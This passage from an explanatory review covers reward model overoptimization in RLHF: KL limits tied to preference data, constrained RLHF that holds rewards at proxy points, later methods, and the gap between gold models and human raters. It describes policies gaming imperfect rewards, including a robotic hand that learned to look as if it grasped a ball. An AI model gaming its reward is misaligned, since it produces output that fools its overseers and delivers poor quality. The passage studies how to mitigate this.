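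In this model, the bound holds for any way of turning the comparisons into a reward, including an ensemble. But the model treats the true rewards of different texts as independent, so a comparison gives no information about texts outside it. Real reward models generalise to new texts, partly because of their pretraining, so separately pretrained ensemble members may add information that the comparisons do not contain.

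Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score, both under best-of-N sampling and under a method that reweights the policy's outputs. This supports the idea that a safe KL limit depends on the amount of preference data. A designer who sets only a KL penalty might overlook this dependence.

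### Constraints on a composite reward

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards for different qualities. One reward was METEOR, and the other came from a classifier that checked whether the line had the same intent as the one a person wrote, such as asking a question or giving information.

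As a stand-in for true quality, they used an average of three overlap scores (two versions of BLEU, and ROUGE-2) and three measures of variety and length, rather than a large reward model. When they trained on METEOR or on intent alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the training reward's value when the evaluation score peaks its proxy point.

With two rewards, the proxy point of each depends on the other. The team fitted a surface to the evaluation scores at different combinations of METEOR and intent, and its highest point did not match the two separate proxy points. The three-text example from the theory section shows why. When only metric one is rewarded, quality peaks at an average score of about 0.53, because above that the bad text C becomes too common. If metric two keeps C rare, quality can rise until the model always writes A, where metric one averages 0.6.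 So the same score of 0.6 on metric one can indicate gaming in one run and excellent text in another.

The most successful version of the method keeps each reward at its proxy point and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting model. If $t_i$ is the target for metric $m_i$, it solves

$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[m_i] = t_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

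Training turns the constraints into weights, known as Lagrange multipliers, and looks for a solution to

$$\max_p\ \min_{w}\ \Big[ -\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_i w_i\big(\mathbb{E}_p[m_i] - t_i\big) \Big]$$

A metric's weight rises while the metric is below its target. When the metric exceeds the target, the weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. A conditioned reward also uses a threshold, but that threshold determines whether a single output earns a reward, whereas these constraints apply to the average over all outputs.

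For fixed weights, this is the same problem as training on a weighted sum with a KL penalty. So if training reaches the optimum, a well-chosen weighted sum can produce the same result as the constraints. The advantage of constraints is that the designer chooses target scores and the program finds the weights.

This version achieved a higher final evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, although the team had tuned those weights over ten runs. A version that treated the targets as minimums scored almost as high. A version that maximised the weighted sum while using the targets as upper limits did less well, probably because its reward and constraints conflicted. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced the score, as did using the separate proxy points instead of the joint one. When training lasted three times as long, the constrained method maintained its performance better than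 fixed weights did, but one of its three runs became unstable.

Finding the targets requires access to the true score. The first procedure measures this score repeatedly during ten training runs, then fits the surface. A second procedure searches within a single, longer run. It trains towards several combinations of targets, checks the true score at each, and moves towards the better ones. This used far fewer training steps than the first procedure and still gave good results, although in one example the search stopped at a combination that beat similar ones but was not the best overall. With real users, each check would need new human ratings.

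The evaluation score is a weak measure of quality. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose it so that both rewards would have a proxy point, not to represent human preferences. In one of their examples, a university has just rejected the speaker. A reply saying that somewhere wasn't "a big enough place to be a professor" scored 0.66, higher than the 0.62 for "What do you mean? Did something happen to you?" The experiment shows that constraints can hold rewards near the values that maximise a chosen score, but not that readers would like the resulting text.

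Later papers have taken up parts of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single learned reward model, using a gold model to find several proxy points and choosing the most conservative. Constraints can therefore limit optimisation even when there is only one reward. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the lack of a guarantee that the final policy converges under standard training, where existing theory covers only the average of the policies over the run. But its thresholds are minimum requirements, which do not stop a metric from rising beyond the point where it is useful.

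None of these methods has eliminated metric gaming. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation against an imperfect reward still inevitably harms true quality at high KL divergence. The remedies it lists include stopping training early when warning signs appear.

### Where people differ from a gold model

A gold model has flaws, and the simulation counts a text that exploits them as excellent. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters' labels rewarded the wrong behaviour, so even a perfect model of those labels would have rewarded it.

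People have consistent biases, and *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* cites evidence that complex or assertive wording can sway them. Random label flips do not reproduce these biases, because they favour no particular kind of text and so have less effect as the data grows. If every member of an ensemble learns such a bias, adding more members will not remove it.

The ensemble results also don't carry over directly to metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, because these can't be retrained with a new random seed to get different errors.
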